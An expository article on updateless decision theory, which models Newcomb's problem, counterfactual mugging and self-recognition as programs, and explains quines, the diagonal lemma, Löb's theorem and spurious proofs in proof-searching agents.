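# Self-referential formulations of updateless decision theory and what they can be proved to achieve

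## Programs, proofs and updateless choice

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that are computer programs, or that can usefully think of themselves as programs. An agent following an ordinary decision theory revises its beliefs based on what it has observed, then takes the action with the best expected result. An agent following UDT skips the revision and chooses the action, or plan of action, that gives the best result assuming its own algorithm outputs it. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong, and much of the later work appeared there or in technical reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

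The rule refers to "the agent's own algorithm", which is the algorithm that follows the rule, so the program must contain, or be able to compute, a description of itself. Mathematical logicians have known how to build such self-descriptions since the 1930s. They have also proved theorems that limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and these limits affect what anyone can guarantee about a UDT agent's choices.

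### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. In the version told in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a superintelligence called Omega sets a transparent box and an opaque box in front of a person, who may take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. All hundred of Omega's predictions observed so far have been correct.

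One argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. If p is the probability that it is, the opaque box alone brings 1,000,000p dollars on average, while both boxes bring 1,000,000p + 1,000. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that the people who do so leave with a million.

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, strips the story down to code. The world is a program U that takes no input and returns a utility, here a sum of money. The agent is a program A that U calls. Let action 1 mean "take only the opaque box" and action 2 "take both":

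```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The two calls stand for different events, Omega's forecast and the agent's decision, but A is deterministic and takes no input, so both calls return the same number. U therefore returns 1,000,000 if A returns 1 and 1,000 if A returns 2. The argument for taking both boxes also relied on two cases that no program A can bring about: taking both boxes when the opaque one is full (1,001,000) and taking only the opaque box when it is empty (0).

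*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes the same point with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's move as an independent event with probability p of cooperation computes an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. So it defects, its copy does too, and both get 1. Since identical programs give identical answers, the payoffs 3 and 0 were impossible, and the agent should have compared 2 with 1.

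### Dai's proposal

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) puts the reader in the position of a decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and to an input string X that contains all its memories and sense data, and it must return an output string Y. Dai asks what follows if the algorithm returns Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Every program that calls the algorithm on X then receives Y. The output also determines how a program runs if it calls a different subroutine that always agrees with the algorithm, or one that returns only the first bit of the algorithm's answer. Dai called these effects the logical consequences of a choice. The physical universe is treated as another program, or more generally as a mathematical object, that contains the algorithm.

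In full, the agent carries a list of world programs P₁, P₂, … that it cares about and a utility function V over the ways they might run. On receiving X it considers every possible output Y and forms a probability distribution P_Y over the execution histories E₁, E₂, … of those programs, on the supposition that it returns Y. It then outputs the Y that makes this sum largest, taken over all combinations of histories:

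Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · V(E₁, E₂, …)

The probabilities come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he acknowledged was a placeholder. Nobody had a theory of how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. In 2010 Slepnev replaced the subroutine with formal proof, and most theorems about UDT concern agents of this kind.

In Dai's world programs, the letter that names the agent stands for the agent's actual source code. The agent knows this code through quining, a trick for writing programs that compute their own text, but nobody tells it where in the world its copies are. Readers sometimes took the letter for a label marking the agent's location, a mistake Dai corrected in a reply to AlpheNeil's summary of the theory.

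Some of these ideas predate Dai's post. Dai wrote it because Eliezer Yudkowsky had not yet published a related theory, timeless decision theory, and drew on forum discussions of that theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with separately discovering the idea that an agent should weigh its options by varying the output of its algorithm, whereas causal theories vary only the physical act.

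### Why "updateless", and why policies

Dai's agent never discards a world program when an observation contradicts it. If the agent finds that its output on X makes no difference to some programs, it can leave them out of the comparison, but it doesn't set their probability to zero and rescale the rest.

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem in which updating changes the agent's choice. Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. An agent that updates on this news sees only a loss of $100, so it refuses. An updateless agent evaluates paying over both branches as they stood before the toss, gets ½ · (−100) + ½ · 10,000 = $4,950 against $0 for refusing, and pays. Causal decision theory judges an act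 by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory judges it by what one should expect on learning of it. According to the LessWrong overview *Updateless Decision Theory*, both of these leading theories refuse. Either would have agreed to pay if asked to commit early enough. To make paying seem less odd, AlpheNeil's summary treats Omega's prediction as another point at which the same player moves. The player must then answer without knowing how the coin fell, and agreeing to pay costs $100 on tails and earns $10,000 on heads. Nesov left open whether giving up money for a benefit that exists only in the other branch counts as winning.

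An agent that doesn't update can still learn. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent takes the history of draws as input and states a probability that the next ball is red. It earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The function from histories to predictions with the best average score over all possible draw orders gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities, but the agent reaches them by choosing this function.

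That example involves a whole function from histories to predictions, which Dai's first formulation did not quite allow. It evaluated single outputs for the one input that had arrived. In February 2010 Dai published a case where this goes wrong and changed the rule. The LessWrong overview gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing unless the agent would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent sees heads and thinks it would choose $20 on tails with probability q, whatever it does now. Then choosing $20 has expected value 20q and choosing $10 has expected value 10(1 − q), so the agent takes $10 if q is below one third. Under the revised rule, the agent finds the best policy, meaning the best mapping from inputs to outputs, and gives the output that policy assigns to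 its input. The best policy here is "always $20", so the agent takes $20. The two versions are often called UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. For an agent without input, such as A in the Newcomb program, a policy is just an action and the versions agree.

### The trouble with "if A did a"

Dai's question has the form "what if A returned this instead of that?", which is a strange thing to ask about a deterministic program, because A returns one particular value. If that value is 1, then "A() = 2" is false in the way that "7 is even" is false, and no course of events consistent with the definition of A could make it true. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. U() is also a fixed number, since U has no variable to set and its code already determines its output. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, contrasts this with ordinary control problems, where the solver is given a variable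 to set and a function that shows how the outcome depends on it.

The obvious way to put "if A did a, the result would be u" into logic is the material conditional A() = a ⇒ U() = u, which we will call an action-outcome implication. A material conditional is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. So if A in fact returns 1, the implications "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 0", "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000" and "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000,000" are all true. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, remarks that it is just as true that another choice would have made Santa appear. Logicians call such conditionals vacuously true.

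This can lead an agent to choose badly even when all its beliefs about its options are true. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post considered a world that yields 1,000 if A returns 1 and 5 otherwise, and an agent that is confident that returning 1 would yield 1 and returning 2 would yield 5. The agent therefore returns 2. Both beliefs are then true, the first vacuously because the agent does not return 1, but the agent gets 995 less than it would have by returning 1.

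Vacuous implications can be provable as well as true. Soares and Fallenstein take three actions, High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. One can prove in a formal system, from the program's code, that it does not return Med. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one can also prove "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". A procedure that rates each option by the best outcome it can prove for it, and that considers Med before High, will therefore rate Med as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein question whether something that always gives the answer Low, such as a rock with the word written on it, is an agent. In this example the program is inspected from outside. When an agent inspects itself, the proofs it finds also affect what it does, so a spurious proof (a valid proof of an implication that holds only because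 the agent does not take the action) can influence its choice.

### Formal systems and oracles

A formal system S consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of inference, all precise enough for a machine to check that they are used correctly. One common rule lets us infer Q from P and P ⇒ Q. The usual choice of S is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, successor, addition and multiplication ("x + 0 = x" is one of them) and include mathematical induction. PA is only about natural numbers, but we can encode programs and their runs as numbers, so "A() = 1" abbreviates a long sentence of arithmetic.

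A proof in S is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. In outline, the proof of A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000 for Newcomb's problem starts by assuming that A() = 1. Then the prediction is 1, so the opaque box holds 1,000,000. The choice is also 1, so U returns the content of that box. The proof uses the code of U but nothing about how A works internally.

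S is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves about numbers and programs is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. An example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the enlarged system is consistent even though the axiom is false. Slepnev's 2011 post contains a correction on this point. He had written that S is inconsistent if it proves that the agent won't take some action and the agent then takes it. A reader pointed out that the right word was "unsound". The agent's action makes a theorem of S false, but S need not prove that the agent took the action.

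□P means "S proves P". For example, if S is PA, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true. Proofs are finite strings of symbols that one can code as numbers, so □P is itself a sentence of arithmetic, and S can prove things about what S proves. P and □P are different claims. S is sound if □P ⇒ P holds for every P, but by Löb's theorem S can prove □P ⇒ P only when it also proves P.

A search for a proof never ends if no proof exists. One can stop after proofs of a certain length, but Slepnev objects that this limit is an arbitrary constant that doesn't come from the world program. A provability oracle is an imaginary device that avoids the problem by deciding, for any sentence, whether S proves it. If S is PA, the oracle returns "no" for "2 + 2 = 5", whereas a search through PA's proofs would run forever. A halting oracle, which decides whether a given program ever stops, can do the same job. To find out whether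 S proves P, one asks it about a program that goes through all proofs in S and stops at the first proof of P. No ordinary program can replace such an oracle. Soares and Fallenstein find this acceptable because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm.

### Fair problems

A guarantee about UDT needs a definition of the worlds it covers, because a world program's payoff can depend on things other than the agent's choices. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of a being that kills your family unless you are an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". Similarly, a world program could read the source code of A and pay $1,000,000 if it has an even number of characters. Two agents that always make the same choices could then receive different payoffs, and the one with an odd number of characters couldn't get the money by choosing differently.

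A decision problem is fair, or extensional, if the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and not on how the agent arrived at it. Where the agent has inputs, read "policy" for "action". Newcomb's problem in the form above is fair: put any other program with the same output in both places where U calls A, and U returns the same sum. (Slepnev's 2011 post uses "unfair" in another sense, for worlds where S proves no outcome at all for some action.)

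A fair problem can still penalize a policy that does well in other problems. Another reply to Nesov introduces No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request and nothing to anyone who would have paid. This reward depends only on the agent's policy, so it is fair in the sense used here. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying earns $4,950(1 − p) on average and a policy of refusing earns $10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. This is consistent with UDT, since the best policy depends on the prior probabilities of the worlds in which the policy matters.

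Fairness also gives "what if the agent acted differently?" a definite meaning, at least from outside. In a fair problem without inputs, there is a function f from actions to payoffs such that U() = f(A()) whichever program is used as A. The payoff of an action that A does not take is then what U would return if A were replaced by a program that takes that action, and the best action is the one that maximizes f. However, the agent does not receive f. It has the code of U, where its own program may appear several times or in rewritten form, unmarked.

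## How a program or a formula can refer to itself

An agent that reasons about what would follow if its own algorithm returned some action needs a description of that algorithm. Its program can store part of its own text and compute the rest. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that a programmer can always arrange this. The program cannot store its complete text in quotation marks, because it would also contain the quotation marks and the code that uses the quotation, and so would be longer than that text.

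### The recursion theorem

Programs are finite texts, so a program can take the text of another program as input. Let g be any computable procedure with two inputs, a program text p and an ordinary input x. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that, on every input x, behaves as g does on the inputs e and x. For instance, if g(p, x) is x plus the number of characters in p, then e adds its own length to any number it is given.

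The proof needs one operation on texts. If v is a program with two inputs, let s(v, w) be the one-input program that runs v with the text w as its first input. We can produce s(v, w) mechanically, for example by adding a line at the top of v that sets the first input to w. In particular, s(v, v) runs v with v's own code as its first input.

1. Let m be the program that, on inputs v and x, computes g(s(v, v), x).
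2. Let e be s(m, m).
3. On input x, e runs m on the inputs m and x.
4. By the definition of m, the result is g(s(m, m), x), which is g(e, x).

This construction isn't circular, because the text of m contains instructions for computing g and s but doesn't contain m or e. When run, m applies s to whatever text it receives, and e gives it the text of m. If g runs forever on the inputs e and x, then e runs forever on x.

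Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, proves the theorem for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computers. A machine that uses its own description computes it at the start of the run, rather than starting with it on the tape, and then carries out its task. The theorem also holds for any general-purpose programming language. Another version, which Fenner adapts from the logician Raymond Smullyan, gives two programs that each have the code of both. Slepnev's setting is similar, since the world program U calls the agent A, and A needs the text of U to reason about payoffs.

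### Quines

A quine is a program that prints its own text. Here is one in Python:

```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The first line stores a template. In the second line, `t % t` replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of the template and `%%` with `%`, which produces the text of the whole program. The template corresponds to m in the proof, and the completed text corresponds to s(m, m).

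A program can also keep its text and use it:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(decide(me))'
me = t % t
print(decide(me))
```

After the second line runs, the variable `me` holds the text of all three lines. Here `decide` stands for any procedure that takes a program text and returns an action. A complete program would also need the definition of `decide`, both in the code and in the template. In a UDT agent, `decide` would work out what follows if the program `me` returns a given action. The agent needs no special ability to introspect, because it can examine `me` as it would any other program.

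One of Fenner's exercises is to write a program that answers "That's me!" when it receives its own source code and "Nope, not me" otherwise. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a LessWrong post, uses this kind of comparison in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's source. Its program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the opposing program would then defect.

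### Knowing the code but not the answer

The text of a deterministic program without input settles what the program returns, but the program can have this text without knowing the answer. It could try to find out by running itself. Consider an agent that does this and then returns the opposite, with `me` again holding its own code:

```
def A():
    if run(me) == 1:
        return 2
    else:
        return 1
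```

The recursion theorem makes A a legitimate program, but A never halts. Suppose A returned 1. Its run of `me` is a run of the same program, so it would also return 1, and A would then have to return 2, which is a contradiction. Supposing that A returns 2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. When A is run, it starts another run of A, which starts another, without end. Fenner sets a version of this program as an exercise.

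The result is quite different if A looks at what a formal system S proves about it. With a provability oracle we can write:

```
def A():
    if S_proves("A() = 1"):
        return 2
    else:
        return 1
```

The A in the quoted sentence stands for the program's own code, which it obtains by quining. Since the oracle always answers, A always returns something. If S proved A() = 1, A would return 2 and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, it does not prove A() = 1, and A returns 1. We can work this out but S cannot, because our argument assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* deliberately includes a step like the one in A.

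A related program needs no oracle and gives a short proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Fenner's program R searches all possible proofs in S for a proof that R runs forever, and halts if it finds one. If S had such a proof, R would find it and halt, so S would have proved something false. A sound S therefore has no such proof, and R runs forever. S cannot prove this true statement, and because S is sound, it cannot prove the false negation either.

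### The diagonal lemma

Gödel's own argument of 1931 used a formula of arithmetic where Fenner uses a program. The general tool is the diagonal lemma. For every formula C(x) of arithmetic with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that PA proves

B ⇔ C(⌜B⌝),

where ⌜B⌝ is the number that encodes B. In other words, B is provably equivalent to the claim that B has the property C.

Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, argues that mathematical logic is first of all a study of computation, and derives the lemma after showing that PA can represent every computable function. The proof then closely follows the one for programs. If v encodes a formula with one free variable, let d(v) be the code of the sentence you get by replacing the variable with the number v. This replacement is computable, so PA can express it and verify its results. Given C, let M(v) be the formula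 C(d(v)), let m be its code, and let B be the sentence M(m). Then B is C(d(m)), and d(m) is the code of M(m), which is B itself. PA can verify that d(m) = ⌜B⌝, so it proves that B is equivalent to C(⌜B⌝).

The lemma lets us define an agent as a formula. Let the sentence A mean "the agent takes action 1", and suppose that the agent takes action 2 if A is false. Let W mean that a certain good outcome occurs, which may depend on A. We want an agent that takes action 1 exactly if PA proves that doing so brings the good outcome:

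A ⇔ □(A ⇒ W).

This would be circular as a definition, because A appears on the right, possibly inside W as well. We therefore replace A on the right with a variable x for the code of a sentence. The resulting formula C(x) means "PA proves that the sentence with code x implies W, where W is written with that sentence in place of A". C(x) is an ordinary formula of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence A for which PA proves the equivalence we wanted.

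In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking only the opaque box, and let W be "the agent gets exactly $1,000,000". PA can prove A ⇒ W from the rules of the problem alone, so the right side of the equivalence holds and the agent takes only the opaque box. Like an agent with a provability oracle, this agent is a specification that may be impossible to run.

### Löb's theorem

With "not provable" as the property C, the lemma gives Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ⇔ ¬□G. If PA is consistent, G is unprovable and therefore true. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the sentence H obtained by leaving out the negation, so that PA proves H ⇔ □H. At first it seems that H could be either true or false. Three years later Martin Löb showed that H is provable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. This follows from a more general theorem that if S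 proves □P ⇒ P, then S proves P.

The proof uses three facts about provability in PA and similar systems:

- (a) If S proves P, then S proves □P. S can check any particular proof.
- (b) S proves □(P ⇒ Q) ⇒ (□P ⇒ □Q). Putting a proof of P ⇒ Q together with a proof of P yields a proof of Q.
- (c) S proves □P ⇒ □□P. This is fact (a), stated and proved inside S.

Suppose now that S proves □P ⇒ P. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". The derivation then goes as follows, where every line is a theorem of S:

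1. L ⇔ (□L ⇒ P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □L ⇒ □(□L ⇒ P), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □L ⇒ (□□L ⇒ □P), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L ⇒ □□L, by (c).
5. □L ⇒ □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L ⇒ P, from line 5 and the assumption □P ⇒ P.
7. L, because line 6 is the right side of line 1.
8. □L, from line 7 by (a).
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

If we used "true" in place of "provable", a similar argument would prove any statement P. It starts with a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then P". Assuming the sentence is true, P follows, so we have shown that if the sentence is true, then P. This conditional is equivalent to the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and P follows. Logicians call this Curry's paradox. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids it because provability doesn't automatically imply truth. Line 5 only reaches □P, and the step to P in line 6 depends on the assumption that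 S proves □P ⇒ P.

Programs that act on proofs about themselves can satisfy this assumption. *AI cooperation in practice*, by Slepnev under his LessWrong name Cousin it, describes a program that knows its own source code and tries all proofs up to some length. If it finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and if it finds nothing it returns 0. Slepnev argues that the program returns 1, but his proof is complicated, partly because of the limit on proof length. The argument is short if the program uses a provability oracle instead. Let P be "the program returns 1". The code implies that if S proves P, then the program returns 1, so S proves □P ⇒ P. By Löb's theorem, S proves P. The oracle reports this, and the program returns 1.

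The program would return 1 even if returning 2 brought a much larger reward, because nothing in the code refers to rewards. If the code checked 2 first, the same argument would show that the program returns 2.

### What Löb's theorem does not give

Löb's theorem requires that S prove □P ⇒ P, not just that □P ⇒ P be true. If S is sound, □P ⇒ P is true for every sentence P, including 0 = 1. But S cannot prove □(0 = 1) ⇒ 0 = 1, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove 0 = 1. Since this implication amounts to the claim that S is consistent, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

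S also does not prove (□P ⇒ P) ⇒ P for every P. If it did, taking P to be 0 = 1 would give a proof in S that S is inconsistent. S does prove □(□P ⇒ P) ⇒ □P, the version of Löb's theorem proved inside arithmetic, but the conclusion there is that P is provable, not P itself.

The box must also refer to the system that does the proving. For example, PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent proves "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". We cannot conclude that this stronger system proves 0 = 1, because the sentence is about proofs in PA, not proofs in the stronger system.

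An agent that reasons in S therefore can't adopt "whatever S proves is true" as a general principle within S. A person who trusts S can learn from the oracle that S proves P and conclude that P is true. In Slepnev's example, □P ⇒ P is provable because of the program's code, not because of a general trust in S.

### Three things called a fixed point

People describe all these constructions as fixed points, and so it's easy to assume that a guarantee about one kind applies to the others.

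A program that has access to its own code is a fixed point in the sense of the recursion theorem. Fenner also proves an equivalent theorem of the logician Hartley Rogers: for every computable transformation f of programs, there is a program R that behaves like f(R). R and f(R) can have different code. For example, if f adds a comment line to every program, f(R) is longer than R but behaves the same.

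A sentence such as G, H or L is a fixed point in arithmetic, meaning that it is provably equivalent to a statement that involves its own provability. When the conditions of the fixed-point theorem of provability logic are met, one can find an equivalent sentence without self-reference.

In ordinary mathematics, a fixed point of a function f is a value x with x = f(x). A function may have none or many. Some theories of choice look for a fixed point, such as a belief that remains correct once the agent acts on it. In Gary Drescher's metacircular decision theory, proposed in 2009, an agent chooses which facts to ignore when it evaluates its options. It then applies that choice to the choice itself, revising it until it stops changing. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) objects that the result may depend on where the agent starts. An agent that begins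 with causal decision theory at 7 a.m. could settle on a rule that takes account of predictions based on its code only where the code has a physical effect after 7 a.m. This rule is stable because, according to causal decision theory, the agent would gain nothing by changing its response to earlier predictions.

The table compares the three senses for two equations, "my answer is my answer" and "my answer is the opposite of my answer". The possible values are 1 and 2, so the opposite of x is 3 − x.

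| | Value | Program that runs its own code | Sentence about its own provability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | x = x: both values are solutions | Never halts | H ⇔ □H: provable |
| Opposite | x = 3 − x: no solution | Never halts | G ⇔ ¬□G: true but unprovable, if the system is consistent |

The recursion theorem provides a program in both rows, but this doesn't mean that the program returns an answer or that the corresponding equation has a solution.

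### The diagonal in timeless decision theory

A self-reference of this kind appeared in decision theory before Slepnev's proof-searching agents. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gives a rule that chooses the action a for which this sum over outcomes o is largest:

Σ Utility(o) · P(this computation yields a ⇝ o | rest of universe)

"This computation" refers to the computation of the whole rule, including the search for the largest sum. Yudkowsky notes that a formal version would use a "Godelian diagonal", but he doesn't construct one.

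The arrow ⇝ stands for an operation on a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows lead from causes to effects. To work out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, Yudkowsky uses a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl called "surgery", which involves cutting the variable's node off from its causes, setting its value by hand, and recalculating everything downstream. Yudkowsky performs the surgery on a node for the abstract result of the agent's computation, rather than on the agent's physical act as in causal decision theory.

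He argues for such nodes with an example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to compute 123 × 456. Someone who has inspected both machines completely but hasn't done the multiplication doesn't know what either will display. If this person learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, they will expect the same number on Venus. The usual rules for causal graphs don't allow this correlation if the only common ancestors are physical facts that the person already knows. The graph therefore needs another node for the result of 123 × 456, with arrows to both displays. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and Omega's prediction both depend on the agent's computation. Setting the result to "take only the opaque box" changes both, so the calculated payoff for this option is $1,000,000.

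The surgery also prevents a mistake that self-knowledge makes possible. Yudkowsky's other post borrows an example from Drescher in which an agent chooses among actions A₁, A₂ and so on, where action Aᵢ is worth i. The agent has found that A₇ is worth 7 and now considers A₆. It knows that it maximizes utility, so it reasons that if it chose A₆, then A₆ would have to be worth at least 7, when in fact it is worth 6. In timeless decision theory, the surgery cuts the output off from the calculation that produces it, so the agent cannot draw conclusions about that calculation from the supposed choice. Yudkowsky suggests that the same cut may be necessary to stop an infinite regress, since the formula would otherwise have to model its own output to decide on it.

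The diagonal determines only what "this computation" refers to. The rule also needs a graph of where the computation affects the world, and Yudkowsky had no general method for drawing one. He claimed without proof that the formula, set up correctly, solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He listed some cases as incomplete, including computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly. For example, a predictor might analyse the agent's code without running it. The graph would then need an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction, even though no copy of the agent ran.

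## How the agent recognises itself in the world

A world program has no labels marking which parts are the agent. It may contain the agent's code, a translation of that code, or a predictor that reaches the same answer by another route. The agent has to work out which of these depend on its choice, and we call this the identification problem.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) introduces a broader form of the problem with two characters. Alexei acts on a universe from outside and sees what happens. Emmy is part of her universe, so when she acts, one part of it acts on another, and it isn't obvious what "choosing" means for her. She is also smaller than her universe and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. The agents in Slepnev's setting have the whole text of U, so they don't have Emmy's storage problem, but it still isn't obvious what "choosing" means for them.

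### A predictor with different code

In the Newcomb program U, Omega's prediction was a call to A. Nesov changes this in *Controlling Constant Programs*. The prediction now comes from a program `agent2`, which gives the same answer as A but need not resemble it in any other way:

```
def U2():
    prediction = agent2()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
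        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

For example, `agent2` could be a translation of A into another programming language.

A commenter on Nesov's post asked why the agent doesn't replace the call to itself with each action in turn, run the world program, and choose the action that pays most. This works in the original U because both calls have the label A. In U2, the agent would replace the call that makes the choice but leave the one that makes the prediction. The prediction then stays the same for both options, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the prediction is, and the agent returns 2. Since `agent2` gives the same answer, the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Searching U2 for exact copies of its own code wouldn't help the agent, because it would still find only the choice.

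An agent that knows its own code and looks for proofs in S can do better:

1. agent2() = A(), from the code of the two programs.
2. If A() = 1, then by line 1 the prediction is 1, so the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and U2 returns 1,000,000.
3. If A() = 2, then by line 1 the prediction is 2, so the opaque box is empty and U2 returns 1,000.

Lines 2 and 3 are action-outcome implications, and they favour action 1. For the original U, S could prove such implications without looking inside A. Line 1 requires looking inside A, so here the agent needs the self-description that the recursion theorem provides. In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a reader asked what proof search adds to simple substitution. Slepnev answered "not much", except that the agent will notice a call to `agent2` if the two programs provably return the same value.

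### Control without a control variable

Nesov calls a program without input, such as U2, constant. In an ordinary control problem the payoff depends explicitly on the action, but in U2 the dependence is implicit. The agent has separate definitions of A and U2, and has to infer how U2 depends on A.

Nesov argues that an explicit dependence can mislead even when it is correct. His third version of Newcomb's problem passes the agent's action to the world as a parameter:

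```
def U3(action):
    prediction = agent2()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    if action == 1:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The payoff is U3(A()), so this is the same problem as U2. But the parameter makes it look as if the agent controls only `action`, and with the prediction held fixed, U3(2) is always $1,000 more than U3(1). Nesov's remedy is to substitute A() for the parameter, disregard where the substitution was made, and work out all the dependencies from scratch.

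Nesov argues that an agent can control a program even though the program's code already determines its output. The agent usually can't infer whether "A() = 1" is true, but it can make it true by returning 1. If it has proved "A() = 1 ⇒ U2() = 1,000,000", returning 1 also makes U2() = 1,000,000 true. Nesov calls the pair of implications in lines 2 and 3 a "moral argument" for returning 1. Since the agent takes only one action, the implication for the action it doesn't take is vacuous.

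On this account, a problem statement only has to describe the actual world and how to compute its value. The agent works out the worlds that would result from other actions by proving implications. The same method shows what the agent doesn't control. If a world program returns the tenth prime number, the agent can prove that the payoff is 29 if the agent returns 1, and 29 if the agent returns 2.

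The world program doesn't have to call A. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, Nesov described a version where the choice and the prediction come from two programs, `agent1` and `agent2`, and the agent knows its own code as `agent3`. If the agent can prove that both are equivalent to `agent3`, it decides exactly as before. Nesov named this "ambient control" because the agent affects the world wherever something depends on its output, rather than from one location.

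His follow-up post, *notion of preference in ambient control*, lets the agent use any correct definition of its action, even one that provides no method of computing it. The form of the definition still matters. "A()" and "1" may refer to the same number, but the agent knows how to perform only "1", because it hasn't yet found out which action "A()" is. The statement "if A() = A(), then U() = U()" is provable but doesn't help the agent decide what to do. A useful implication has to link "A()" to an action the agent can carry out directly.

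### Proof search compared with marking the agent by hand

Soares and Fallenstein claim that a general search for proofs "obviates the need to identify the agent in the environment". They contrast this with using a graph like Yudkowsky's, in which one node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm. To draw such a graph, someone has to decide which physical processes run that algorithm. That can be hard, because a precise model of the world describes transistors or molecules, the agent may be spread across several machines, and an opponent may run the same algorithm in another language or in deliberately obscure code. The proof-searching agent needs only the code of the environment and a description of its own algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein argue that some formal proof will identify the agent, however the environment contains it, and derive what follows from its choice.

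They are right that the agent's program needs no separate part for locating itself, but, as they acknowledge, the proof then has to locate the agent. They also note that the algorithm can identify the best policy only if there is a proof that this policy leads to a good outcome. So S has to prove as a theorem what the person drawing the graph would otherwise specify, and nothing guarantees that S can prove it.

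If someone correctly marks both calls to the agent in U2 by hand, substituting each action gives 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. Vacuous implications can't arise, because this method runs a different program for each action and never reasons from a false assumption. We defined the payoff of an untaken action in a fair problem the same way. But whoever places the marks must already know that the prediction depends on A, which is the hard part of Newcomb's problem.

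### Which programs count as copies

For a proof-searching agent A, a copy of A is a program that A can prove returns the same value as A. Counting every program that in fact returns the same value would include coincidences when the programs take no input. Suppose Omega fills the opaque box according to a program `always_one`, which always returns 1. The box is always full, so the agent should take both boxes and get $1,001,000. But if A returns 1, meaning it takes only the opaque box, then "always_one() = A()" is true. An agent that assumed this equation could infer that if it returned 2, `always_one` would also return 2 and the box would be empty. It would then take only the opaque box, which makes the equation true and costs it $1,000.

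Requiring a proof usually prevents this mistake. S proves `always_one() = 1`, so any proof that `always_one() = A()` would give a proof that `A() = 1`. As long as the agent doesn't find such a proof before it acts, it won't mistake `always_one` for a copy of itself.

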